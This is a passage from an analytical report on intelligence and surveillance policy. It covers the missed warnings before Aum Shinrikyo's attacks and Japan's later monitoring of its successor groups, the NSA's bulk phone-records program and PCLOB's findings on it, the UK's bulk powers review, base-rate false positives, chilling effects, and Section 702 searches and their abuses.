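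| January 1995 | Kyle Olson, an outside analyst, judged Matsumoto a terrorist rehearsal and predicted a sarin attack on the Tokyo subway | Olson and his readers |
| 28 February 1995 | Members abducted a man whose sister belonged to the group | Police in Tokyo |

### Why nobody put them together

Japanese law barred the authorities from investigating the "religious activities or doctrine" of a recognised group. Police could still investigate crimes, but Japanese experts and officials told the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that this was difficult or impossible in practice because officials interpreted the protection so broadly. They did so because the post-war law, written under strong American influence, was meant to prevent a repeat of the imperial government's persecution of religious groups before and during the Second World War.

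This explains much of the hesitation, and probably why the officers in Yamanashi did not come back with a warrant. But it can't be the whole explanation, and the officials who blamed the law were also partly excusing themselves. A Japanese court convicted Aum members of breaking land-planning rules in 1990, and Miyazaki police took up the innkeeper's complaint. In March 1995 the police prepared to search Aum's premises while it still had its religious status. The immediate reason for the search was an abduction, and the police had had a comparable case in 1989, when a whole family disappeared.

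Divided jurisdiction probably mattered more for the smaller signs. Each prefecture runs its own police force, and the incidents fell to at least five of them. The Miyazaki police knew of Aum from a robbery case, and the Yamanashi police from a bad smell. The Senate staff did not name divided jurisdiction as a cause, but Japan later amended its police law to let a prefectural force pursue organised crime beyond its own borders, so the government evidently thought it was a weakness. It explains less about the summer of 1994, because Nagano and Yamanashi are neighbours and unexplained fumes appeared in both within twelve days.

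The Nagano investigation had also gone wrong for another reason, which was that investigators suspected a local man, a former chemical salesman who kept chemicals at home. They thought he had released the gas by accident while mixing weedkiller. None of his chemicals could have had that effect, and witnesses had seen people in a vehicle releasing some kind of gas. He was a false positive, and investigating him took time that could have been spent on Aum. As with Iraq's aluminium tubes, basic technical checks could have ruled out the investigators' theory.

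At the start of 1995 the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported that police had found traces of a sarin by-product in soil near Aum's Yamanashi compound. The finding linked the nerve agent to the area around the compound more than two months before the subway attack, although it did not prove who had attacked Matsumoto.

Foreign services were little help. A senior American law enforcement official told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that "they weren't on our radar screen", even though Aum had an office in New York and many of its published predictions concerned a war with the United States. The journalist Schreiber recalls in *Out somewhere* that the Israeli embassy's press officer in Tokyo showed him Aum's magazine on 6 January 1995, but only because the two were sharing information on antisemitic publications.

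The lack of foreign attention was the least important of the four explanations, because the victims, the compound and the most serious complaints were all in Japan. Foreign agencies might still have discovered Aum's search for weapons in Russia or its chemicals in Australia if they had paid attention to the group.

### Whether more surveillance would have helped

The police had names, addresses and complainants, which were enough to suspect Aum without data on the Japanese population. A determined investigation of the Sakamoto case, or a search warrant in July 1994, would have targeted the group and affected few people outside it.

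A small piece of evidence suggests that even modest police pressure worked. After the police visit in July 1994, Aum apparently destroyed the vehicle it had used at Matsumoto because it feared that officers would find it. The Senate staff thought that losing the vehicle may have forced the group to use a cruder method in Tokyo. If so, the visit may have saved many lives, even though the officers never got past the gate.

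The first of two good objections to this view is that it relies on hindsight. Japan had recognised roughly 200,000 religious groups, nearly all of them law-abiding, and nobody has published a count of how many others had drawn complaints from angry relatives. Investigating every group that drew such complaints would have produced many false positives. This is a strong argument against acting on relatives' complaints alone, but a weak one by late 1994, when the signs included arrests, a missing family and traces of nerve agent.

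The other objection is that a raid can set off the attack it is meant to prevent, as seems to have happened in March 1995. Asahara learned of the raid about two days before the attack. The Senate staff reported that Aum had infiltrated parts of the police and the military, and that members had broken into the Tokyo police department to steal driving licence data. Wider surveillance would have given more information to a police force that was already leaking it, and might have given Aum more to steal.

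Once the police did act, they carried out more than 500 raids at about 300 locations and arrested 398 followers between 23 March and 4 September 1995. The charges ranged from murder to minor traffic and licensing offences, so officers were evidently using any law they could. Some of those arrested had probably done little wrong beyond belonging to Aum.

### The failed biological programme

Aum also tried and failed to make biological weapons. Members worked on several agents, including anthrax, and in 1992 some travelled to Zaire hoping to obtain the Ebola virus. After their arrest, members said they had been spreading anthrax from their Tokyo headquarters at about the time of the fumes in June 1993.

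In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Danzig, Sageman and Leighton investigated what went wrong and concluded that chemical weapons are more accessible to terrorists than biological ones. Their team interviewed leading members of the cult, some of them on death row (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). At the launch, Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said that a trained chemist can follow written instructions, whereas "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

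Aum had money, laboratories, scientists and years in which the police mostly left it alone. If it still could not carry out a successful biological attack, a handful of amateurs in the 1990s would have had little chance. Its chemical attacks did work, but they killed far fewer people than Aum intended.

But Aum was only one group, with an erratic leader who dictated its priorities, and a better-run group might have recruited people with the right practical experience. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, counts only one other known non-state attempt of this kind, the anthrax letters of 2001, so there is almost nothing to compare Aum with. He also finds that repeated failure did not deter Aum. A group may therefore keep trying without an agency getting any warning, because a failed release may leave no patients. In June 1993 the only outward sign was a complaint about the smell, and nobody discovered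 its cause until almost two years later.

### Banning the group, or watching it

Japan withdrew Aum's religious status in October 1995, according to the United States Department of State's *Aum Supreme Truth (Aum)* (2000). The government then sought to outlaw the group by dissolving it under the anti-subversion law, which required a clear danger that the group would commit such violence again. The decision belonged to the Public Security Examination Commission, a panel separate from the intelligence agency that brings such cases, and on 31 January 1997 the commission declined to dissolve the group. A former cabinet minister called the refusal "extremely regrettable", according to the Apologetics Index, a website that archives news on religious groups.

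Aum then revived its activities and clashed with residents in many parts of the country. Parliament responded in 1999 with two laws aimed at the group. One of them allows continuing surveillance of an organisation whose members committed indiscriminate mass murder as part of its activities. An article on a Japanese news site, 日本時事新聞's *公安調査庁、オウム真理教の観察処分の更新を請求 9回目 報告事項に金品受け取りの仕組みを追加* (2026), sets out the procedure:

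1. The head of the Public Security Intelligence Agency, a domestic intelligence service, consults the national police chief and applies to the commission.
2. The commission considers the evidence and the group's reply. It can order surveillance for up to three years if, for example, the organiser of the murders still influences the group and there is a continuing need to know what it is doing.
3. The group must report its officers, members and assets within 30 days and then every three months. Agency officers can enter and inspect its premises, and anyone who obstructs them faces a penalty.
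4. The commission can renew the order for as long as the conditions hold. If the group withholds reports or blocks inspections, the commission can also ban it from using buildings or accepting gifts for up to six months at a time.

The law applies only after a mass murder, so it would not have allowed anyone to monitor Aum before the Matsumoto attack. It addresses the risk that the same people will attack again, and correcting the failures of 1989 to 1995 is left to ordinary policing.

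The commission first ordered surveillance on 28 January 2000. It has renewed the order eight times, at three-year intervals, most recently on 12 January 2024. The current term ends on 31 January 2027, and on 2 November 2026 the agency applied for a ninth renewal. It also asked the commission to make the groups report how they raise money.

Three successor groups are the main targets. Aleph and a smaller group that the agency calls "Yamadara no Shudan" openly revere Asahara. The third, Hikari no Wa, does not, and the agency says it is hiding its devotion to escape surveillance. This argument has the same weakness as the CIA's dismissal of Iraq's explanation for the tubes, because the agency treats both displaying Asahara's portrait and not displaying it as signs of danger. The agency does offer some positive evidence in its annual review, *内外情勢の回顧と展望*, which says Hikari no Wa displays Buddhist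 paintings that it identifies with Asahara and visits places connected with him. A Tokyo court nevertheless annulled the surveillance of Hikari no Wa in 2017, but an appeal court restored it in 2019.

Japan executed Asahara in 2018, but the Public Security Intelligence Agency still maintains that he has "absolute influence" over all three groups. The agency relies on this claim to meet the condition about the organiser of the murders. Asahara can still inspire followers, but because he is dead he can never renounce violence or lose interest, so on this reading the condition may never lapse. The agency's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2022) also lists the fear and anxiety of local communities among the reasons for the 2021 renewal. That fear is understandable, but it is poor evidence that an attack is likely.

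Between the 2024 renewal and the end of October 2026, the agency inspected Aum facilities 106 times. On 27 October nine officers spent more than seven hours on the 27th inspection of an Aleph building in Yokohama. The published findings were photographs of Asahara and teaching materials containing his sermons. No successor group has carried out a mass-casualty attack since surveillance began, but nobody can tell how much of this is due to the inspections and how much to the imprisonment of the people who ran the weapons programme. The agency's best argument for continuing is that the groups still recruit. Jiji Press' *Aum Shinrikyo Successors Continue to Gain New Young Members* reports that more than 860 people joined the three groups in the decade to 2023, and Aleph is believed to have approached recruits without giving its name.

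The groups object that the surveillance violates the constitutional guarantee of religious freedom. The commission answers that the restrictions are necessary and reasonable, according to The Japan Times' *Aum must prove itself harmless* (2003). American lawyers had raised the religious-freedom issue before the 1999 law. Barry Fisher, who chaired an American Bar Association subcommittee on the subject, travelled to Japan to investigate claims of persecution and called a country's reaction to such claims "a test of basic freedoms", according to the Cult Education Institute's *Alleged Persecution of Cult Investigated*.

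Restrictions on Aleph have tightened since 2023. In September 2026 the commission issued its eighth six-month order, which bars the group from using all or part of 15 sites and from accepting gifts (公安審査委員会, *決定の概要*, 2026). According to its statement, the commission based the order on incomplete reports in February and May, not on any new sign of violence (公安審査委員会, *談話*, 2026). In December 2024 a court rejected a claim for one million yen in damages over the first of these orders (裁判所, *再発防止処分取消請求事件*, 2024).

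The September decision also treated Asahara's second son as a member and officer of Aleph who had secretly guided its personnel and finances. He denies this. Jiji Press' *Ex-Aum Leader's 2nd Son Seeks Damages from Govt* (2026) reported in April that he was suing the government over an attempt to inspect his home. He had told the court that he had never belonged to Aleph and did not believe in Aum. He was 32, and had been about a year old when his father's followers attacked the subway.

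## Bulk collection of American phone records after 2001

Japanese police had the names of suspects before the Tokyo attack but did little with them. After al-Qaida killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, the US government worried about unidentified plotters, and the NSA began collecting the call records of most Americans. It did so at first on the president's orders alone, then with the FISA Court's approval from 2006 until the bulk collection ended in late 2015. The public evidence suggests that the program contributed very little to counterterrorism.

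### The fear of a second attack

On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush ordered the NSA to start an electronic surveillance programme inside the United States, codenamed Stellar Wind and now usually called the President's Surveillance Program. Goldsmith (2004), who reviewed the programme for the Justice Department, wrote that it was meant to counter further attacks on American territory by detecting communications that would reveal terrorists.

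The NSA intercepted the contents of some international calls and emails when it had reason to think one party was linked to al-Qaida. It also collected metadata in bulk. Metadata is information about a communication, such as who called whom and when, but not its contents. The NSA did all of this without court orders.

Officials soon learned that Osama bin Laden had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist around a campfire in Afghanistan, according to Time. The journalist Ron Suskind described the White House briefing on this meeting in his book *The One Percent Doctrine*, and dated the briefing to November 2001 in an interview, Democracy Now!'s *The One Percent Doctrine*. Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly concluded that even a 1% chance of such scientists helping al-Qaida get a bomb should be treated as a certainty in deciding how to respond. Suskind read out the passage about Cheney's conclusion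 in PBS's *The One Percent Doctrine*.

This reasoning is partly right. If a bomb would kill 100,000 people, a 1% chance of it amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, which justifies a large effort. But treating that chance as a certainty overstates the expected deaths a hundredfold, and a government that did so for every such threat could not rank them. The rule also doesn't help a government choose a response, because the gravity of a threat doesn't make any particular programme good at detecting it.

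The dates rule out the simplest connection between the doctrine and the surveillance, since Bush had signed the first order a month before Cheney's remark. The doctrine fits the renewals better. Bush had to renew the programme about every 45 days, and the Offices of Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) explains how officials prepared each renewal:

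1. CIA analysts wrote an assessment of the terrorist threat. At first they did not know what it was for.
2. The CIA director's chief of staff added a paragraph, which a senior White House official had originally supplied, stating that terrorists had the ability and the intention to attack the United States again.
3. CIA lawyers checked whether the memorandum made a compelling case for renewal, and asked for more threat information if it did not.
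4. The CIA director signed it. No director ever refused.

Staff who later took over the drafting called these documents the "scary memos" and understood that describing a threat would probably lead to renewal. The process mainly tested whether al-Qaida was still dangerous, which hardly anyone doubted, and did much less to test whether the surveillance was finding plotters. The inspectors general described the memoranda as covering al-Qaida threats in general and did not single out nuclear weapons, so fear of those weapons was probably only part of the case for continuing the surveillance.

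The legal checks were weak too. Until 2003 one lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, John Yoo, assessed the whole programme, and his supervisor did not know about it. The attorney general approved the first order on the day he learned of the programme. Yoo's successors found that he had misdescribed some of its activities. In March 2004 several senior officials came close to resigning, and Bush halted the bulk collection of internet metadata. The FISA Court allowed it to resume later that year under a different law.

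The FBI had to follow up the programme's tips. In 2004 its lawyers sampled those from the first three years and found that 1.2% had made a significant contribution, meaning they had helped to identify a terrorist, deport a suspect or develop an informant. Two years later the lawyers examined every lead from the wiretapping part of the programme between August 2004 and January 2006, and found that none had been useful. These figures come from the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), which stayed secret until a lawsuit forced its partial release. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Report shows doubts about value of NSA* (2015) summarised them. Censors removed the descriptions of successes, so the public version may make the programme look worse than it was.

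Robert Mueller, then the FBI's director, told the inspectors general that a low share of useful tips did not make a programme worthless. He was right that one good tip could have been worth thousands of bad ones, but officials mostly struggled to name specific successes. Secrecy also made the programme less useful. Some tips arrived with too little detail to act on, and the CIA had briefed many senior managers on the programme but few of the people who did the daily work.

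### From one number to thousands

In May 2006 the FISA Court took over the approval of the phone-records part. The legal basis was Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The public learned of this in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked classified documents to journalists. The most detailed official account is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The Board, known as PCLOB, is a US agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. It described a process with five steps:

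1. About every 90 days, the court ordered certain telephone companies to hand over nearly all their call records, including those of purely domestic calls. The companies sent new records every day and had to keep the order secret.
2. The NSA stored the records for up to five years. They listed the numbers involved and the date, time and length of each call, but nothing of what anyone said.
3. To search them, an analyst needed a starting number, called a seed. One of 22 NSA officials had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the seed was associated with a terrorist organisation named in the court's orders. No judge checked each seed.
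4. Software then found every number in contact with the seed (the first hop), every number in contact with those (the second hop), and every number in contact with those in turn (the third hop).
5. The NSA passed numbers that looked important to the FBI and other agencies. In the first three years it sent 277 reports containing about 2,900 numbers.

The NSA used slightly fewer than 300 seeds in 2012, which sounds narrow. But the reach of a search grows very quickly with each hop. PCLOB assumed for illustration that every number has 75 contacts who have not already appeared in the search:

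| Hop | Calculation | Numbers reached from one seed | Numbers reached from 300 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75 | 75 | 22,500 |
| Second | 75 × 75 | 5,625 | about 1.7 million |
| Third | 75 × 75 × 75 | 421,875 | about 127 million |

The true total was probably lower, because friends tend to share friends and different suspects may know the same people. If this overlap left each number with 40 new contacts instead of 75, the third hop from one seed would reach 64,000 numbers, less than a sixth as many. But a single number that many people call, such as a bank's helpline, could connect a suspect to a whole city. The NSA removed some of these numbers from the data.

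In January 2014, President Barack Obama ordered the third hop dropped. Under PCLOB's assumption, this would shrink the search by a factor of 75.

From late 2012 the court also allowed the NSA to run all approved seeds automatically and keep the results in a separate database, the "corporate store". Analysts could search this store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, without suspicion about the number they typed in. The suspicion rule therefore stopped protecting people once their numbers appeared within three hops of an approved seed, and the court's orders did not require a record of these searches.

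### What the searches contributed

The government gave PCLOB twelve examples of success. The Board examined what the phone records had added to each investigation beyond what the FBI already had:

- In 2009 investigators discovered a plot by Najibullah Zazi to bomb the New York subway by monitoring emails. The phone records supplied an unknown number for one of his accomplices, but the FBI already knew about the man.
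- Also in 2009, surveillance of an extremist in Yemen led the FBI to a group in the early stages of planning to bomb the New York Stock Exchange. The phone records repeated connections that the FBI had found by other means.
- In the case of David Headley, who helped to organise the 2008 Mumbai attacks, the phone records only confirmed data that the FBI had obtained separately. The same was true of three other cases.
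- In 2007 a search linked a number in Somalia to one in San Diego. The FBI identified its user as Basaaly Moalin and found that he and three others were sending money to al-Shabaab, a Somali terrorist group.
- In the remaining five cases, the records helped investigators to rule out an American connection to a foreign plot.

Moalin was the only suspect the programme helped to identify in seven years, and he was not planning an attack. The FBI had investigated him before, and his number was already connected to open cases. PCLOB concluded that the programme had "minimal value" against terrorism and had made no concrete difference to the outcome of any investigation involving a threat to the United States.

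Officials often argued that the programme could have prevented the attacks of 11 September. In early 2000 the NSA was listening to calls at an al-Qaida safe house in Yemen, but it did not know that one caller, the future hijacker Khalid al-Mihdhar, was in San Diego. A national database of calls would have shown this. But as PCLOB pointed out, the NSA knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked American telephone companies who was calling it. The agencies had also failed to share what they knew, as with Curveball. The CIA knew that al-Mihdhar had an American visa and did not tell the FBI.

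The programme gave no advance warning of the subway plot, the attempted airliner bombing of Christmas 2009 or the attempted car bombing in Times Square. Some officials compared it to fire insurance, which is worth having even if the house never burns down, and seven years is a short time to judge a defence against something as rare as nuclear terrorism. But nuclear plotters would presumably be at least as careful with their telephones as the people behind those three plots, so it is hard to see why the records would work better against them.

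### The courts, Congress and the successor

PCLOB also concluded that the programme was illegal, although two of its five members disagreed. Section 215 covered records "relevant" to an investigation, and the majority thought the word lost its meaning if it covered every call in the country.

In May 2015, a federal appeals court in New York held in *ACLU v. Clapper*, a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union, that Section 215 had never authorised bulk collection. The court did not decide whether the programme violated the Constitution.

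The following month Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection under Section 215. From then on, the telephone companies kept the records, and the government could request those within two hops of a number the FISA Court had approved.

The searches still covered an enormous number of calls. FCW reported that in 2018 the government had 11 targets but received more than 434 million call records, some of them duplicates, or nearly 40 million per target.

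The new system produced little intelligence for the money. PCLOB found in 2020 that it had cost over $100 million in three years and that data errors kept recurring. Only 15 intelligence reports had used the records, and two of them contained information the FBI did not already have. That is more than $50 million for each report with new information. Setzer (2020) recounted in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Call Detail* that after one of these reports the FBI vetted a person and took no further action, and after the other it opened an investigation. PCLOB noted that the NSA had already suspended the system in early 2019 after weighing its intelligence value against its costs and its legal and technical problems. The authority expired on 15 March 2020.

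That September another appeals court ruled on the programme's only real success, the case of *United States v. Moalin*. The judges held that collecting the phone records had violated the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and might well have been unconstitutional, but they upheld the four men's convictions because the records had not tainted the evidence at trial. After reading the classified file, they wrote that it did not support the impression officials had publicly given of the programme's role in the case.

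### Why a British reviewer was more favourable

In 2016, while Parliament was considering the Investigatory Powers Bill, the British government asked David Anderson, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, to examine bulk surveillance. Anderson (2016), in *Report of the Bulk Powers Review*, considered four powers:

- Bulk interception takes communications as they travel, mainly those of people overseas.
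- Bulk acquisition takes call records and similar metadata from telecommunications companies.
- Bulk equipment interference means hacking into many devices at once.
- Bulk personal datasets hold information on large numbers of people, such as a travel database.

Big Brother Watch's *David Anderson publishes his Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016) quotes Anderson as finding "a proven operational case" for three of the powers and a distinct but not yet proven case for bulk equipment interference. He called bulk interception vital to the agencies and thought the alternatives usually fell short.

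Much of the disagreement arises because the reviewers had different questions to decide. In a note on the publication of the *Bulk Powers Review* (2016), Anderson, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, stressed that he had considered only whether the powers were operationally useful and whether other methods could have done as well. PCLOB had to weigh a programme's usefulness against its harm to privacy, and it also ruled on legality, so it could easily object to a power that met Anderson's test.

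The British powers also differed from Section 215. Bulk interception can collect the contents of foreign communications, from which an analyst can learn far more than from a list of domestic calls. PCLOB was less critical of Section 702, which also collects the contents of messages. The British agencies used their powers against spies, hackers and serious criminals as well as terrorists, while the NSA could search the main Section 215 database only by starting from phone numbers it suspected were linked to terrorism.

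But bulk acquisition closely resembles the Section 215 programme, and Anderson judged it valuable in several fields, including counterproliferation. Speed may explain some of the difference between the British and American assessments. PCLOB accepted that asking each telephone company in turn takes longer than searching one database, but found no American case in which the delay would have mattered. The British agencies may have had such cases, but outsiders can't easily check because the published descriptions of British operations leave out most of the details.

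Anderson had two months to examine all four powers, from his terms of reference on 7 June to his final report on 7 August, according to the civil liberties group Liberty (2016). PCLOB spent about seven months, mostly on one programme and the court that approved it, and could trace each of the twelve examples. This makes PCLOB's finding more convincing on the American phone records, but it doesn't show that Anderson was wrong about Britain.

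Parliament kept all four powers in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Anderson's 2023 *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* covered, among other things, the effectiveness of the rules on bulk personal datasets.

### Why an accurate test still flags innocent people

Suppose an agency tries to find terrorists by testing everyone's records for suspicious patterns. Assume that 300 of 300 million people are plotters, or one in a million, and that the test catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. That is far better than anyone has shown to be possible for rare and varied plots.

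The test flags 297 of the 300 plotters. It also flags 1% of the 299,999,700 innocent people, which is 2,999,997. Of the roughly 3 million people flagged, about one in 10,100 is a plotter. If checking each person took ten hours, the agency would need 15,000 investigators working full-time for a year.

The general formula for the share of flagged people who are plotters is

share = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p)),

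where p is the proportion of plotters in the population, s is the proportion of plotters that the test catches, and f is the proportion of innocent people that it wrongly flags. When p is tiny, the result depends almost entirely on f. Cutting f to 0.1% still leaves 300,000 innocent people flagged. For half of the flagged people to be plotters, f would have to fall to about one in a million. Better software, including AI, might reduce f, but it would have to do so ten-thousandfold.

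Defenders of the phone-records programme reply that the NSA did not search this way. PCLOB confirmed that every search of the main database began with a specific seed, and the agency told the Board that it did not look for patterns across the population. This is a good reply because a suspect's contacts are much more likely to be plotters than people chosen at random are.

How far it holds depends on the number of hops. The table below applies the same test to the people reached from 300 seeds, using PCLOB's figure of 75 contacts and treating each number as one person. It makes the very generous assumption that all 300 plotters are somewhere in each group:

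| Group tested | People | Innocent people flagged | Flagged people who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop | 22,500 | 222 | more than half |
| Second hop | 1.7 million | about 17,000 | 1 in 58 |
| Third hop | 127 million | about 1.3 million | 1 in 4,300 |
| Whole population | 300 million | about 3 million | 1 in 10,100 |

The false positives are manageable at the first hop, but by the third, starting from a known suspect little more than doubles the odds.

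The reply also assumes that the agencies have chosen the right seeds and that the plotters are in phone contact with them. A person working alone, or a group like Aum Shinrikyo that nobody is watching, will not be near any seed. Starting from known suspects worked well against Khan's network, whose central figures the agencies had identified.

Even where the reply is correct, it is a better defence of searching records than of collecting everyone's. An agency that starts from a known number can ask the phone companies for that number's calls, as the American government could have done with the safe house in Yemen. Bulk collection helps only if the companies would be too slow, or would have deleted the records before the agency knew which number to ask about.

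### Effects on lawful behaviour

Besides producing false positives, bulk collection may change the behavior of people who never come under suspicion. Call records can be very revealing. PCLOB repeated a privacy group's example of someone who called an HIV testing service, then a doctor, then a health insurer, all within an hour. The Board expected journalists' sources and members of controversial groups to become more reluctant to use the telephone, but it did not measure this.

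The best-known attempt to measure such an effect is *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016). It compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on topics related to terrorism, including "jihad" and "car bomb", before and after Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 (The Washington Times, 2016). Wikipedia makes the number of views of each article public. The topics came from a Department of Homeland Security list, so Penney did not have to decide which ones might attract the government's attention.

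Monthly views fell by nearly 30%. The fall was larger for topics that people in a separate survey had rated as especially sensitive, according to Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016). A general loss of interest in terrorism would not obviously explain this larger fall.

Penney could not randomly assign people to learn about the surveillance, so other events may explain part of the fall in page views. For example, the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably raised interest in terrorism shortly before the disclosures, which would make the later fall look steeper. Page views also don't identify readers, so nobody can tell from the totals how many people stopped reading altogether and how many found the same information elsewhere.

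The study also cannot isolate the effect of the phone-records programme, which did not monitor what people read online. Snowden revealed several programmes at about the same time, and Penney measured the reaction to news of them all. People could hardly react to surveillance they had never heard of, so this particular harm began when the programmes became public.

People read less about "nuclear enrichment" and other topics, according to Common Dreams' *Snowden Revelations Led to 'Chilling Effect' on Pursuit of Knowledge* (2016). A few of those who stopped reading might have had bad intentions, but the base rates suggest that nearly all were students, voters and others with ordinary reasons to be curious.

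## Section 702: surveillance of foreigners through American companies

When Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, it left in place Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which the agencies value far more. Section 702 lets them collect foreigners' emails, calls and messages held by American companies. The collection starts from chosen targets, so it avoids most of the false positives that come from searching a whole population.

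Section 702 suits counterproliferation because someone buying parts for a weapons programme has to write to suppliers, and may well use an American email service. Some of the suppliers are American, and the FBI can search for their messages without a warrant. Congress has argued about those searches for years. The law lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection has continued under a court approval that runs until March 2027.

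### From certification to search

No judge approves the individual targets. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains the legal framework, which works in five steps:

1. The attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification. It covers a category of foreign intelligence and includes rules for choosing targets, protecting Americans' information and searching the results. The FISA Court reviews it and can approve it for up to a year. In 2023 there were three certifications, covering foreign governments, terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The court has since approved one on drug trafficking, ExecutiveGov reported.
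2. NSA analysts choose targets. A target must be a foreigner whom the analyst reasonably believes to be abroad and expects to have intelligence of the certified kind. The analyst doesn't need probable cause, or any suspicion of a crime.
3. The government orders a communications company to help. The company can challenge the order before the FISA Court, and the court can hold it in contempt if it loses and still refuses.
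4. The company hands over messages to and from the target's email address or phone number. The NSA usually keeps them for up to five years and shares some with other agencies. The FBI receives the data on about 3% of targets, according to the US Intelligence Community's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026).
5. Analysts search the stored messages. If the search term identifies an American citizen, resident or organisation, the search is a US-person query. An FBI agent needs a reason to expect that it will find foreign intelligence, and approval from a supervisor or an FBI lawyer. Since 2024 the law has mostly barred searches meant only to find evidence of a crime.

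### How a supplier's emails enter the database

Suppose a company in Ohio makes corrosion-resistant valves, which both chemical plants and uranium enrichment plants use. A trader abroad emails its sales manager, Anna, to ask for 40 of them. The NSA already suspects he is buying for a foreign nuclear programme and has made his email address a target under the counterproliferation certification. His email provider is American, so it has to hand over his messages, including everything Anna wrote to him.

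Nobody targeted Anna, and the law forbids the NSA to target the trader as a way of watching Anna. Her emails are classed as incidental collection. They contain prices, drawings and perhaps remarks about her health or her boss, and all of it stays in the database.

An analyst who searches for the trader's address will see Anna's side of the conversation. This does not count as a US-person query, because the search term belongs to a foreigner. But if an FBI agent hears from customs that Anna's company has been shipping odd orders and searches for her address, that is a US-person query. It could return her messages to any target whose data the FBI holds, on any subject. The emails might show that she asked what the valves were for and turned the order down, or that she agreed to mislabel the crate.

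The warrant debate concerns only searches that start from Anna. Even the strictest bill would still let analysts read her emails while reading the trader's.

### What the government says it has done against weapons

The US Intelligence Community's *FISA Section 702 Value* (2024), published during an earlier campaign for renewal, gives four examples under counterproliferation:

- In 2023, US-person queries by the FBI turned up intelligence on a potential illegal transfer of technology that could help to make biological weapons. It possibly involved a foreign government.
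- Another agency told the FBI that an American was in contact with hostile intelligence officers. The FBI searched for the person's messages, concluded that he or she did not know what the officers were doing, and then learned in an interview about a foreign government's attempts to get sensitive information on weapons proliferation.
- Intelligence from Section 702 helped efforts to stop components for weapons of mass destruction from reaching foreign buyers.
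- It supplied some of the most useful material in the classified part of the State Department's 2023 report on compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The agencies also claimed that 70% of the successful disruptions of weapons proliferation that the CIA carried out with other US agencies between 2018 and 2022 "stemmed from" Section 702 data.

Outsiders can check almost none of this. The examples are given without a country, company or device, so a journalist or a court has nothing to follow up. The 70% figure is given without the total number of disruptions, so it could represent seven disruptions or 700. The agencies also did not define a disruption or say how many would have happened anyway, as several supposed successes of the phone-records programme would have.

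Newer claims focus less on weapons. The US Intelligence Community's *FISA 702* (2026), a fact sheet from March, credits Section 702 with a role in 90% of the synthetic-drug disruptions that the CIA enabled in 2025. It gives no equivalent figure for weapons and no example of stopping proliferation. Savage and Barnes (2026) reported that in April the CIA declassified two more successes, a thwarted attack on a 2024 Taylor Swift concert in Austria and the hunt for a Mexican cartel leader. The agencies may have emphasized drugs and terrorism because they thought these would persuade more members of Congress.

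According to the same fact sheet, 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025 contained Section 702 information. Analysts use the material heavily, but the figure doesn't measure how often they could have managed without it.

The best independent evidence comes from PCLOB, whose members can read classified files. In 2023 all five agreed that Section 702 was valuable, according to The Washington Times (2023), although two refused to sign the final report. The Board had been far more critical of the phone records program, so its approval here gives the general claim some credibility. But the public evidence on weapons still consists mainly of the agencies' own summaries.

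### Targets and improper searches

ODNI estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community. That is over 40% more than the roughly 246,000 in 2022. The government has never published an estimate of how many Americans' messages it collects along with the targets' messages. If each target wrote to only one American, and each to a different one, it would collect messages involving about 350,000 Americans.

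The worst known abuses happened at the search stage. Between 2020 and early 2022, FBI staff ran more than 278,000 searches that broke the rules, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an encyclopedia article. They searched for racial-justice protesters, suspects in the Capitol attack of 6 January 2021, journalists, members of Congress and victims of crime. One batch covered 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The Brennan Center's *Civil Liberties Advocates’ Statement on PCLOB Section 702 Report* (2023) quotes the Board's finding that improper searches related to civil unrest alone "numbered in the tens of thousands" in about a year. Court opinions also described surveillance of a sitting state judge, according to the ACLU's *Government Releases New Court Opinions Highlighting Further Abuse*.

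None of these groups had any obvious connection with foreign weapons programmes. FBI staff used a database built for foreign intelligence to look up people who interested them for other reasons. The Church Committee had found similar behaviour in the 1970s.

The FBI then tightened its rules. It changed its systems so that agents had to choose to include Section 702 data in a search, and in 2024 Congress wrote the FBI's approval procedures into law. The number of US-person queries fell steeply:

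| Year | US-person queries by the FBI |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The Record noted that the FBI's letter to Congress did not explain the rise of about a third in 2025. The US Intelligence Community put the compliance rate at 98.9%. If that rate applies to all 7,413 queries, agents broke the rules about 80 times that year, which is a very large improvement.

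However, Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told Congress in January 2026 that the true number might be much higher, because the FBI had failed to track all of its searches (Goitein 2026). Part of the problem is that an analyst who has called up a foreign target's messages can filter them to show only those involving one correspondent. If that correspondent is an American, the analyst sees much the same messages as a US-person query would have found, but the agency may not log the filtering as such a query.

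### Whether a search needs a warrant

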